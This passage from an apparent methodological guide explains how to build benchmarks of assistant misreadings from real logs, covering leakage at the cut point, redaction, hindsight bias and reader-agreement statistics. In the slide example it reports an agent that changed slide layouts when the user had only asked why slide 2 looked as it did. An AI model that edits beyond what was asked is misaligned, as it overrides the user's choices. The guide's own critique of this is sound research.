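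The same rule applies to logged calls. If a company later runs its recordings through a better speech recogniser, or has a person correct the transcripts, the log will show a clear request that the assistant apparently misread. In DIALOGOS, the Italian railway service, a corrected log would show a caller asking for Roma and the system asking about Arona. The item should contain the original transcript, or the original audio for a model that takes audio input. The corrected version is still useful for deciding what the caller meant.

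A small transcription error can ruin a request. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless to the agent, yet scores almost perfectly on word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality. In other cases, the context makes up for bad transcription. When Ye and colleagues corrected their transcripts by hand, GPT-4o with its clicking model completed 10.3% of the 107 tasks. It completed 8.4% with automatic transcripts, and 6.5% when background noise raised their word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%. Each drop amounts to two tasks.

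### Where to cut, and how answers leak past the cut

The input should end right after the request that the assistant misread, no matter when the user corrected the mistake. In the DIALOGOS call about Pisa, ending the input just before the caller's late correction would leave the wrong station in it as an established fact. The tested model would then have to notice an old mistake, which is a different skill from interpreting the request.

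Choosing where to cut the transcript is harder with agents because one response can include dozens of actions. Cutting immediately after the request keeps the agent's interpretation out of the item, provided the tested model has some way to look at the files itself. Cutting after the agent has read files but before it changes anything would save the tested model from repeating the reading, but the choice of files already reflects an interpretation. An agent that has decided on infinite scroll will look for code that handles scrolling, and a model that inherits those search results is more likely to decide on infinite scroll too.

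Few builders would leave the user's repair in the input by accident, but the answer can also get in through project files and summaries.

If the builder copies the project after the session, the files may contain what the assistant built or what the developer replaced it with. Even a copy with the right files can include a version history of later changes, which a coding agent can read with one command.

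Summaries can give the answer away more subtly, because someone who has read a whole session will find it hard to summarise its first 76 turns without drawing on what happened next. For example, "The developer wanted visitors to move between pages of memes" would reveal the answer. Automatic session titles and stored memories can also reveal it if the software updates them after the cut point.

A summary can distort the item even when its writer doesn't know the outcome. To save money, Ye and colleagues gave the models they tested the current screenshot and a description of the earlier steps, which GPT-4o had written from the screenshots and instructions. The tested models therefore relied on GPT-4o's interpretation of what the user had been doing.

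Careful annotators still misplace some cuts. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,014 short clips of first-person video to test whether a model can say what a person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. Annotators tried to end each clip just before the result of the action became visible, and reviewers checked the boundaries. Three new reviewers then audited 756 of the clips and found faults in 32, of which 30 (4% of the sample) needed a different cut-off. In 23 of the faulty clips, the outcome was already visible.

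Pan and colleagues corrected the clips that failed the audit. If the 2,258 clips outside the sample had the same error rate, about 90 of them still end in the wrong place. A separate check of 640 clips found 37 invalid boundaries (5.8%), a slightly higher rate. Conversations are easier to cut than video because they are already divided into turns, but a person who checks only the turns won't notice a leak in the project files.

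They also measured how much leaks raise scores by creating some on purpose. On 508 clips, four models averaged 48.1 out of 100 with the normal cut-off. Ending the clips half a second earlier lowered the average to 44.3. Showing the outcome raised it to 52.0, and showing the start of the next action raised it to 55.1. The largest gains came where the extra footage was most relevant. Seeing the outcome improved the models' account of the person's immediate goal by 7.8 points, and seeing the start of the next action improved their predictions of that action by 13.2 points.

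A builder can run the same experiment on text by testing an item as it stands and then again with the user's repair included. If the score is high and the repair barely changes it, either the request was easy or the input already contains the answer, so the builder should check for a leak.

### Frozen transcripts and rebuilt environments

The simplest item is a frozen transcript, where the model reads the session up to the cut point and writes the next response. All models get identical input, and none of them can break anything. Ye and colleagues cited safety and reproducibility as their reasons for using a version of this, in which the model sees a stored image of a web page and answers with the place it would click. Real websites change from week to week, and an agent using a live shopping site could buy something.

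The drawback is that the tested model can look only at what the first assistant looked at. If the clue was in a file that the assistant never opened, a careful model would try to open it and fail, so the item rewards models that guess instead.

A rebuilt environment solves this by giving the model a working copy of the project and the tools to explore it, but many incidents will be impossible to rebuild. Chi and colleagues had about 470 edits they considered interesting and challenging, and created working tests for 109, even though each environment only had to support one file and its tests. They got a coding agent to install the right packages, but had to write the tests themselves because the agent's tests kept checking for particular strings in the source code.

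Keeping context is easier for companies that own the code. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes CursorBench, the internal benchmark of the company that makes the Cursor code editor. Its tasks come from real sessions of Cursor's engineers, and many involve the company's own codebase. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code (code saved to the project's permanent history) back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a request with a known solution. The requests stay short and often ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also describes the tasks as ambiguous and spread over several files.

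Cursor moved to version 3.1 in May 2026, with harder problems, and Jain warns against comparing scores between versions. He also lists reproducibility as unsolved for tasks that interact with external services. Cursor Blame has the same weakness for misreadings as Meta's pipeline because it starts from code that a developer kept. After a misreading, that code often comes from the correction, so tracing it back would lead to "I meant page links" and miss the request that the assistant misread.

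| | *EDIT-Bench* | CursorBench | *RealWebAssist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of requests | 458 users of a free editor extension | Cursor's engineers at work | Ten recruited participants with assigned tasks |
| What it keeps | Instruction, file, selected code, cursor position | Short request, project files, committed solution | Spoken instruction, earlier instructions, screenshots |
| Environment | One file with tests | A project that an agent can work in | Frozen screens |
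| What is missing | Any conversation before the edit | Reliable copies of external services | Pages nobody visited, and any chance to ask the user a question |

None of the three was built to test misreadings. Whether to freeze or rebuild the context depends on the incident. If the earlier conversation contains the clue to what the user meant, a frozen transcript is enough, because the model's first reply will usually show how it understood the request. The model also needs the files if the clue may be in them.

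### When another model wrote the history

An item with a long history contains replies that the tested model would not have written. In *UXBench*, for example, the average case has about five turns, and the Chinese assistant the logs came from wrote all the replies.

This can bias the result in either direction. Language models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation, so a history full of hasty edits may lead a model that would normally ask a question to make another hasty edit. If one of the tested models wrote the original replies, it continues in its own style while the others continue in another model's style. Builders who use SpecStory exports can't check for this because the exports don't name the model.

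The tested models can't each write their own history, because the user's logged messages respond to the original assistant's replies. If another agent had built a different page at turn 40 of the memes session, the developer might never have asked to paginate at turn 77. A simulated user, like the callers in *EVA-Bench*, can respond to whatever the model does, but then the request no longer comes from the log.

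Ye and colleagues offer a partial solution. For one of their scores, they assess each instruction separately and assume that the assistant carried out all the previous ones correctly, so an early error doesn't affect the scoring of later instructions. But Shaikh and colleagues found that breakdowns tend to cluster, so in real conversations the history of a misreading will often contain earlier failures.

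Those failures belong in the item, along with any corrections the user made before the cut point. A correction at turn 60 could be the best clue to what the user meant at turn 77. The safest approach is to keep the old replies exactly as they were, then test their influence by running the item again with each reply shortened to a plain list of what the assistant did. If a model's interpretation changes, and the list hasn't dropped a relevant fact, the model's score depends partly on another model's style.

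### How missing context changes the verdict

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, showed how much a few extra facts can alter a comparison between models. They took 1,881 vague queries from existing benchmarks and had language models invent the missing details as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added detail might be that the user has hypertension. Judges then chose between two models' answers in three conditions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash; the remainder are ties.

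| Who saw the added details | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini wins | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and both models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

The model judges reversed their verdict once they had the details, but the human judges hardly changed theirs until the two models had also used the details in their answers. The human results cover at most 100 queries per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. The middle row breaks the fairness rule because the judges mark answers against facts that the models never had. Sharing the details also made judges agree with each other more often.

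The details were synthetic and the models date from 2024, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems. Someone building an item from a real incident should not fill gaps with invented context, since a plausible invention can decide what the request meant. Invented details can still help the builder find which gaps matter. If the log doesn't show where the user was, the builder can imagine two or three locations and ask whether the right response would differ. If it would, the item needs the real location to have a single correct reading.

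### Measuring what the item has lost

A builder can check whether trimming has removed anything important by recruiting two groups of readers. One group sees only the item, and the other sees the full log, but only up to the cut point. Each reader writes down what they think the user wanted, or that they can't tell, and the builder compares how often each interpretation appears in the two groups.

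If 18 of 20 readers with the full log think a user wanted page links, but only 11 of 20 readers with the item think so, trimming the log has lowered the share by about 35 percentage points, and the builder should restore context until the gap closes. If the figure is 11 in both groups, the trimming did no harm and the request was probably unclear when the user made it. If readers of the item do better than readers of the log, the trimming may have removed distractions, or the item may give away the answer.

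The groups have to be separate because someone who has read the whole log can't forget it. They also have to be large, because with 20 readers in each, the 35-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points. With 200 items and three readers per group for each item, the margin on the average gap would be around 5 points. The comparison is therefore better for checking a general trimming rule, such as "keep the last ten turns", than for certifying a single item.

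It also misses differences between the log and what the assistant saw, because it compares the item only with the log. If the log lacks the system prompt or file edits made outside the chat, both groups are missing the same information and the gap will look like zero. In very long sessions, the assistant may have seen less than the log contains, because some coding agents summarise old turns when a conversation gets too long for the model. Probably only the company that ran the assistant knows whether this happened.

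### Consent and redaction

Keeping more context exposes more about the user, and the strongest basis for keeping it is the user's explicit permission. *UXBench* took its logs from users who had joined a programme that allows their conversations to be used for research and product improvement. Chi and colleagues let users of their extension restrict what it collected. Ye and colleagues got participants' consent to record their voices and include the recordings in the dataset.

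With opt-in collection, the people who agree may not write like the people who refuse. People doing confidential work are especially likely to refuse, so their requests will be missing.

The SpecStory logs are public, but some of the developers who shared them may not have considered what the files contain or expected them to end up in a benchmark. Rebuilding the environment requires permission to reuse the code as well as the conversation. The repository's licence may allow or restrict copying, and if there is no licence, the owner normally keeps the right to decide. Even a permissive licence doesn't provide consent from a customer whose email address the developer pasted into the chat.

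Builders then have to remove personal data. *UXBench* combines fixed rules with a local language model, so the raw logs never go to an outside service. Chi and colleagues had annotators remove personal details by hand. Hong and colleagues scanned for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar data, then had a locally hosted model rewrite every query in full, aiming to keep the intent and remove anything that could identify the user.

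For an item about misreading, a full rewrite is the riskiest of these methods, because the wording is part of what the item tests. A model has to interpret a request to preserve its intent, so it might make a vague request clear or repeat the original assistant's mistake, and the result would read well either way. Translation carries the same risk. About four fifths of the problems in *EDIT-Bench* are machine translations, which does little harm when the instruction is clear, but another language's word for "paginate" might rule out infinite scroll.

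Replacing single words can do as much damage.

- **Names.** A user with a spreadsheet of staff and countries says "add Jordan". If the redaction software replaces "Jordan" with a tag meaning "person", it has chosen a reading and passed it on to the tested model.
- **Places.** If "Boston" becomes "City A", the model can no longer tell whether 6/7 is in June or July.
- **Filenames.** If "invoices_final.csv" becomes "file3.csv", then "use the final one" refers to nothing.

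It is safer to replace each detail with another of the same kind, such as a different American city or a different filename ending in "final", and to make the same substitution throughout the conversation and files. Ambiguous names need substitutes with the same ambiguity, so Jordan could become Georgia, which is also both a country and a person's name. The builder can then compare a third group of readers, who see the redacted item, with the other groups. Readers of the full log will see personal data, so the users' consent must cover them, which usually means they must be staff of the organisation that collected the data.

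### The context for "could we paginate?"

The input for the pagination incident ends with the developer's message at turn 77. It excludes the agent's plan for a scrollable page, the developer's question about "the next page" and the agent's defence of its work. It also excludes Tang and colleagues' description of the episode, which mentions explicit page controls.

The published account quotes only turns 77 to 80. An item built from that account alone would be a three-word question about an unfamiliar website, and a model could hardly do better than guess or ask. The builder needs the 76 earlier turns. A mention of "page two" or a footer there would favour page links as the interpretation, and a comparison with a social media feed would favour scrolling. The developer may also have corrected the agent about the page's design before turn 77.

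The project files could be just as informative. If another list on the site already had numbered pages, a competent developer joining the project would probably copy that design. The number of memes matters too, since page links make little sense for a collection that fits on one screen. The builder would look for the last version the developer saved before turn 77 and accept that unsaved changes are missing. A version from after turn 78 might contain the infinite scroll code, which would make the agent's reading look like the site's established design.

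Some of the remaining context is harder to get. The system prompt could matter because of the phrase "could we". An agent told to propose a plan and wait for approval should have treated the message as a question, while one allowed to edit freely had more reason to start building. A file of standing instructions for the agent, if the project had one, might include a preference about navigation. The developer's location almost certainly doesn't matter. The site's name might matter if it advertises endless memes, but redaction would remove that kind of detail.

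A frozen transcript would be enough for a first version, because the original agent revealed its reading in its opening plan. But if the site's other pages show what the user meant, the tested model has a fair chance of finding this out only in a rebuilt project. The builder can then test the item by giving it to some readers and all 77 turns to others. If the readers of the full log disagree about whether the user meant page links or infinite scroll, restoring more of the log won't help, and the builder can't count infinite scroll as an error.

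## Whose meaning counts as the intended reading

A benchmark needs a reference reading before it can mark an interpretation wrong. That reading could be based on what the user meant when writing, what the user said afterwards, or what a competent reader would have inferred from the same context. These often agree. When they don't, the most workable approach is to treat the user's intention at the time of writing as the correct reading, the user's later messages as evidence of that intention, and the competent reader's inference as the test of whether a model could fairly be expected to find it.

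### The case for each authority

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic argument for the speaker's intention in *Meaning* (1957). On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have some effect on a listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. This is separate from what the words themselves mean. An assistant that answered "could we paginate?" with "yes, you could" would have understood the words but probably missed what the developer meant. The assistant is also there to serve the user's intention, so a reading the user never had in mind is of little use to them, however well it fits the wording. But nobody but the user can observe that intention, which makes it a difficult standard to apply.

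A benchmark builder can take the intended reading from what the user says afterwards, which is observable. The user knows their own mind better than an annotator does, and deferring to them keeps the builder's opinions out of the benchmark. Tang and colleagues follow a similar rule, counting a misread intention only if the developer visibly pushed back. They don't try to judge preferences, interests or values, because chat logs can't reliably support such judgements. The rule works well for finding failures, but pushback shows what the user wants after seeing the result, which may differ from what they wanted when they wrote the request.

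The argument for using a competent reader's interpretation is that it is fair, because an assistant can act only on the information it has. Grice also described how such a reader would proceed. When a speaker could have meant either of two things, we ask which fits the speaker's evident purpose, so we don't bring a bicycle pump to someone who calls for a pump at a fire. We take people to mean what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise.

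In later work, which Abbaschian summarises, Grice wrote that listeners expect speakers to give enough information and to be truthful, relevant and clear. Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker has left unsaid, but they can reach the wrong conclusion if their background assumptions differ from the speaker's. A competent reader can therefore misread a request even when their reasoning is sound. If a benchmark let readers decide what a request meant, a majority of them could overrule the user who wrote it.

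### Where the authorities disagree

A user who asks for a packing list for "a week in the dessert" means the desert. Any competent reader can tell despite the misspelling, so the request would make a fair item. If a user asks for a table at 7 but meant to type 8, nothing in the message shows the mistake. The user may truthfully say afterwards that they meant 8, but an assistant that booked 7 did nothing wrong, so the incident can't become an item about misreading.

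Users sometimes change their minds. Someone asks for a blue header, sees it, and says it should be green. Blue was the correct reading of the request, so an item that treated green as correct would penalise models that read it correctly. Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what an agent has produced, so logs of coding sessions probably contain many such cases. They are hard to spot because a user who writes "no, green" could just as easily be correcting a typing error.

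In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in 16,596 conversations from a commercial agent platform. Two judge models decided whether the user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. When users changed their intent, they added a requirement, dropped one, replaced one, or moved to a different task. Restricting the count to agreed cases makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous messages that would give a benchmark builder the most trouble.

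In other cases the user had no preference until they saw the result. Suppose someone asks for a chart of monthly sales, gets bars, and only then realises they would prefer a line. The assistant didn't misread their intention about the chart type, because they had none. A fair item would have to accept either kind of chart, and if the chart type was the only reason for the complaint, the builder should drop the case. A clarifying question might not have uncovered a preference either, because the question itself can lead someone to form one.

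If a user had a clear intention but nothing in the context revealed it, a benchmark item with one correct reading would reward lucky guesses. These are also the incidents that builders are most tempted to keep. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry. The head of state doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the difference seems too obvious to mention, and the assistant chooses the more drastic reading. A later correction could establish what the head of state meant, but it would not make the original message any clearer. The builder can still use the incident to test whether a model notices that something important is missing.

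### The slide incident

The slide incident is a good test of these distinctions because the developer's later message seems to settle what they meant. At turn 7, the developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent replied that the theme had been detecting 16:9 and switching to landscape backgrounds, and that it had fixed this by setting the aspect ratio to 4:3, which it called portrait. The developer answered, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape".

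Tang and colleagues conclude that the developer wanted an explanation and that the agent wrongly assumed landscape was undesirable. They add that the developer's next message made the misreading explicit.

Turn 7 on its own supports only part of this. In it, the developer asks for a cause, and the question suggests that something about slide 2 stood out. It could also be a complaint, since people often ask why a window is open when they want someone to close it. Even as a complaint, it doesn't specify which way to change the slides. The developer might have wanted slide 2 to match a set of portrait slides, or the other slides to look like slide 2.

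The developer doesn't mention wanting landscape throughout until turn 9, and then uses the present tense, so we know what they want now but not what they meant by the earlier question. They may have wanted landscape from the start or decided on it after seeing the agent's change. If the reference reading were "make every slide 16:9 landscape", a model would have to predict turn 9 to match it.

A fairer reference reading is that the developer wanted to know why slide 2 was in landscape and had not yet asked for a particular layout. The agent did give a reason, so its mistake was to change the slides as well. Tang and colleagues repeatedly found agents treating a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to edit code. Earlier turns could still change the verdict, because if the developer had asked for a widescreen presentation at turn 3, a competent reader would have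 known which way to correct any slide that didn't match.

The agent also made an error unrelated to interpretation. A 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall, so the edit would not have produced portrait slides even if the developer had wanted them. The item should not test for this error.

### Ranking the evidence of intention

Nobody can observe an intention, so the builder has to infer it from evidence. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from most to least dependable.

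| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the user said before the request | What they wanted before any result could influence them | The plan may have changed since |
| An explicit repair | Which reading the user says they had in mind | The user may describe a change of mind as a correction |
| A result the user accepted | One outcome that was good enough | The user may have settled for it, or had no view on its details |
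| The user's answer when asked again later | Whether they had a view at all | Memory fades, and the user now knows the result |

Earlier statements rank highest because they show what the user wanted and, if they came before the cut point, the assistant could see them too. A repair shows only what the user wanted, so the builder still needs evidence that a competent reader could have worked it out.

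The wording of a repair can show whether the user is clarifying the original request or making a new one. "I meant the roads" clarifies the original request, while "I want the roads" could be a new request, and "actually, let's do the roads" probably is one. Builders who sort repairs by type should put messages like turn 9 of the slide incident in the weaker group, even when they sound firm.

A user's acceptance is good evidence that a result was adequate, which is why Meta's pipeline could rely on it for coding tasks. It is weaker evidence of what the user meant. A developer who accepts a grey "next" button may not have meant grey, or even have thought of a button when they wrote the request.

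Asking the user again comes last because the user may misremember, but it can reveal whether they had an unstated preference or none at all, which is usually unclear from the other kinds of evidence. The builder should preferably ask soon after the session, show the user only the conversation up to the cut point, and include "I hadn't thought about it" among the possible answers.

### Why the right reading looks obvious afterwards

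Someone who knows how an incident ended will tend to overestimate how clear the request was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff reported the original experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, then estimated how likely several possible outcomes had been. Some were also told how the event had turned out. They rated that outcome as more likely than participants who weren't told, even when what they had been told was false. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant.

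In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to estimate how others who didn't know it would answer. They still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

An annotator who has read "how do i navigate to the next page!?" is in a similar position. "Paginate" now seems to clearly mean page links, and an earlier remark that pointed towards scrolling is easy to dismiss. Telling annotators to ignore the repair is unlikely to be enough, since Fischhoff's participants could not set aside what they knew. The readers who judge whether an intention was recoverable must therefore not see anything after the cut point. The builder can't be one of them, having usually found the incident by reading the repair.

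The same precaution applies to judge models. The model that described the pagination incident for Tang and colleagues could see the whole session when it wrote of a "likely expectation" of page controls. That phrase may be right, but it isn't independent evidence that the request was clear at turn 77.

Users can also misremember their own intentions. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A developer who now has numbered pages might likewise sincerely say they had wanted them all along.

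### The standards that laboratories publish

A builder could also adopt the standard that a company sets for its own models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025 versions) similarly tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, without overstepping.

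Both standards are closest to the competent reader, because they describe how a model should use the information it has to work out what someone wants. They are too general to determine what "paginate" means on a page of memes, but they can help with the slide incident, where changing the layout in response to a question looks like too liberal a reading.

A user who asks an agent to fix one bug presumably wants a working program, but that doesn't mean they asked it to fix every other bug it finds. A benchmark of misreadings has to separate misunderstanding a request from taking a different view of how much help to give, or it will penalise models that understood the request.

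A company testing whether its models behave as it intends has good reason to use its own standard for the intended reading. A benchmark that compares models from several companies would do better to state its own rule, because if it used one company's standard, a model trained to follow a different published standard could lose marks for doing what its developer intended.

### Fixing the intention in advance

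Benchmark builders can also avoid having to work out a user's intention by deciding what an imaginary user wants, then writing a request that expresses it badly. Zhang and colleagues do this in Drift-Bench++, which adapts tasks from a simulated shopping site and from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

In one shopping task, the user wants black, wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20, and 14 possible purchases meet all the conditions. A language model then writes a request with a particular fault. If the fault is missing information, the model might replace the $20 limit with a phrase about options within the user's budget.

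The request has to pass three checks before it enters the benchmark.

1. Two judge models see the request and the true intention, and must agree on how they differ. Here, both find that the price limit is missing.
2. A program checks the wording, to confirm that the exact price is gone and the other requirements are still there.
3. The software finds the correct outcomes for the true intention and for the request as written, and compares them. Without the price limit, 25 purchases qualify instead of 14, so the omission makes a real difference.

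The expected difference depends on the fault. A missing requirement should change the result, for example by allowing more answers. A false detail should also change it, but irrelevant chatter should not. The checks rejected 31% of the shopping requests and almost half of those for the shop and the airline. A model told to write a misleading request may not do so, and a benchmark without such checks could contain many requests that lack the fault they are labeled with.

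With this method, the program also records exactly when the simulated user changes its mind. The user can acquire a new goal during the conversation, sometimes because the agent's question touched on a related subject, and does not fully announce the change. In the shop's customer service tasks, one method of asking clarifying questions succeeded 67.6% of the time with these changes and 86.9% without them. If changes of mind have anything like that effect on real conversations, a builder who mistakes them for misreadings will seriously misjudge how well assistants understand requests.

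Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, use a similar approach for RUT-Bench. They start with 234 tasks with known solutions and write a clear version of the user's messages for each. A language model then rewrites each clear version in six ways: leaving out essential details, adding irrelevant ones, inventing details, introducing unrelated goals, adding contradictory conditions, and making the user impatient and hostile. Because all seven versions share the same task, a difference in a model's success rate between them points to the change in the messages as the cause.

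Leaving out details lowered scores the most. Five leading commercial models averaged 42.9% on the clear versions, 38.1% when the user was merely hostile, and 23.5% when details were missing. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Even when a benchmark's creators know what the user meant, a reader may not be able to recover it from the request. The judges in Drift-Bench++ see the true intention, so their agreement shows that the request has the right fault, but not that a reader without the answer could work out what the user meant. Yang and colleagues require that the missing details can be inferred from the conversation, but the model that checks this has full access to the task. Fischhoff's participants were in the same position, and they overestimated what other people could know. Yang and colleagues criticise models for stopping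 to seek clarification instead of inferring the answer, which is fair only if the answer was in the conversation.

The other loss is realism. One shopping request that passed every check in Drift-Bench++ is about jeans in a "3X-Large zz-zmblack color", a catalogue code that few shoppers would type. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that requests written by a model may not capture the unpredictable nuances and hesitations of real people.

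Both teams compared their fault types with real conversations. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 WildChat dialogues, and it placed 22.6% of them in one of the six problem categories, most often the one for missing details. This supports the choice of categories, but the individual benchmark requests are still artificial.

The simulated users also have unusually clear intentions. Zhang and colleagues represent each intention as a list of conditions that a program can check, and they say the method is less suited to open-ended tasks. Their closest example to a user with no view is one who adds a new requirement partway through. A real developer may have only a vague idea of a page that is easier to browse, and no list of conditions.

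Generated requests are therefore most useful for checking the people and models that label real ones. A benchmark builder can mix some into the set, hide the true intentions, and see how often the labellers recover them. If the labellers often fail on requests whose meaning is certain and recoverable, their judgments of real incidents deserve less trust.

### A provisional reading of "could we paginate?"

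The developer's intention at turn 77 is unknown. The only later message relevant to it, the question about "the next page", ranks low as evidence because it doesn't refer back to the request.

Web designers commonly contrast pagination with infinite scroll, so Grice's presumption that people mean what their words normally convey favours reading "paginate" as a request for separate pages. The presumption is weak here because programmers also use "paginate" to mean loading data in batches, as infinite scroll does. The agent used the word in this sense when it wrote "infinite scroll pagination".

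A builder could provisionally set the reference reading as "visitors can move between separate pages of memes". The reading should not specify numbered links, a "next" button or the number of memes on each page, because nothing suggests that the developer had a view on these. It should include that the message was a request for a change, since the developer never disputed that.

The messages after turn 80 could still show that this reading is wrong. Even if they confirm it, the builder has to check whether readers who stop at turn 77 would reach it too.

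## Testing whether readers agree on one reading

A user's intention is recoverable only if people who don't already know it can work it out from what the assistant could see. A builder can test this by showing the item to a panel of readers, asking each one what the user wanted, and tallying the answers. Interpreting the tally is harder, because readers can disagree about a clear request or agree on something the user didn't mean.

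### A blind reading, step by step

1. A few writers read the item up to the cut point. Working alone, each writes down what the user was asking for and what in the context suggested it. They can also answer "I can't tell".
2. Someone who hasn't seen the rest of the log sorts these answers into readings. Two answers belong to the same reading if a single response from the assistant would satisfy both.
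3. Fresh readers get the same item with the list of readings in random order. They choose the one the user most likely meant, or mark "cannot tell", and then tick any others the user could reasonably have meant.
4. When the counts are final, the builder compares the leading reading with the user's own correction.

Nobody in the first three steps may see the repair, because of hindsight bias. The repair can also strongly influence automated judges. In their study of user feedback, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies in light of users' complaints about them. A reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, ranked the new reply above the old one 61% of the time without the complaint and 89% of the time with the complaint included.

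*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) also separated writing from checking. Workers tried to find every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google, and other workers reviewed the results. Two workers writing independently agreed only moderately, with an F1 score of 60.8 out of 100, while reviewed answers scored 89.0 against the researchers' own. People apparently miss readings they would accept if shown them, so one writer is not enough.

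The sorting in step 2 can change the result. If eight of ten readers want page controls, five may mean numbered links and three a "next" button. Counting these separately would lower the leading share from 80% to 50%, even though the reference reading covers both.

The question also has to be about the request, not about what will happen next. Pan and colleagues had three people interpret 320 of their video clips. They could name the person's immediate goal in 91.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68. For the next action, the figures fell to 70.8% and 0.44.

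### Measuring agreement

Suppose ten fresh readers take the pagination item. In this invented example, eight choose page controls, one chooses infinite scroll and one can't tell.

The simplest measure is the share choosing the leading reading:

s = n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of readers who chose the most popular reading, and N is the number who answered, including those who couldn't tell. The share is 8/10, or 0.8.

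Entropy describes how the answers spread out:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the share of readers who gave answer i, with "cannot tell" counted as an answer. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when readers split evenly between two answers. In the example, it is 0.92. Entropy is most useful for distinguishing items whose most common answer has the same share. If six of ten readers choose page controls and the other four all choose infinite scroll, entropy is 0.97 and the request has a serious rival reading. If those four give four different answers, entropy is 1.77 and they may just be confused.

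A share of 0.8 looks decisive, but it comes from only ten people. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 8 of 10 readers choose the same reading, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all competent readers who would choose it runs from 0.49 to 0.94. Nearly all competent readers might therefore understand the request the same way, or they might be evenly divided. Adding readers narrows the interval slowly.

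| Readers | Choosing page controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A builder who accepts every item with at least eight votes out of ten will also accept about one in six of the items on which only 60% of all readers would choose the favoured reading. If 80% of the sampled readers choose a reading, the sample must include about 50 readers for the builder to be reasonably sure that the true share is at least two thirds, which means 10,000 judgements for 200 items. Starting with ten readers per item and adding forty only where the result is unclear needs fewer judgements. The builder should fix the rule for adding readers in advance, because recruiting until the result looks good would make the confidence interval meaningless.

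Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement across a whole set of items:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Pₒ is the proportion of items on which two readers agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Dₒ and Dₑ are the observed and expected amounts of disagreement. Alpha can handle more than two readers, missing answers, and partial overlap when readers tick several readings. Both measures need the same categories for every item, but an answer such as "infinite scroll" doesn't apply to a request about Jordan, so someone has to recode the answers, for example as "reference reading", "another reading" or "cannot tell".

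Kappa can also be misleading when most items are clear. Suppose two readers both choose the reference reading on 90 of 100 items, and each reader alone chooses it on five of the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but they would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. A builder should use kappa or alpha to check the procedure on the full set of candidates, and the shares to decide about individual items.

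### Why readers disagree

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes plausible variation between people's labels from mistakes such as slips of attention. The two look the same in the label counts, so a benchmark builder needs other ways to separate them.

Showing people their own work later can reveal careless answers. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. One item paired the claim that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the second claim as following from the first, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected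 the explanation for that label.

Annotators did not reaffirm 221 of their 1,933 explanations, or 11%. Removing these raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and it reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing rejected answers leaves less to disagree about. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because they read a good argument, not because they had been careless. Even after the strictest filter, items still had an average of 1.28 different labels, so not all of the variation was error.

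Giving the same readers many items also helps. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzes the VariErr data with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators, so a reader who gives unusual answers everywhere doesn't make every item look ambiguous.

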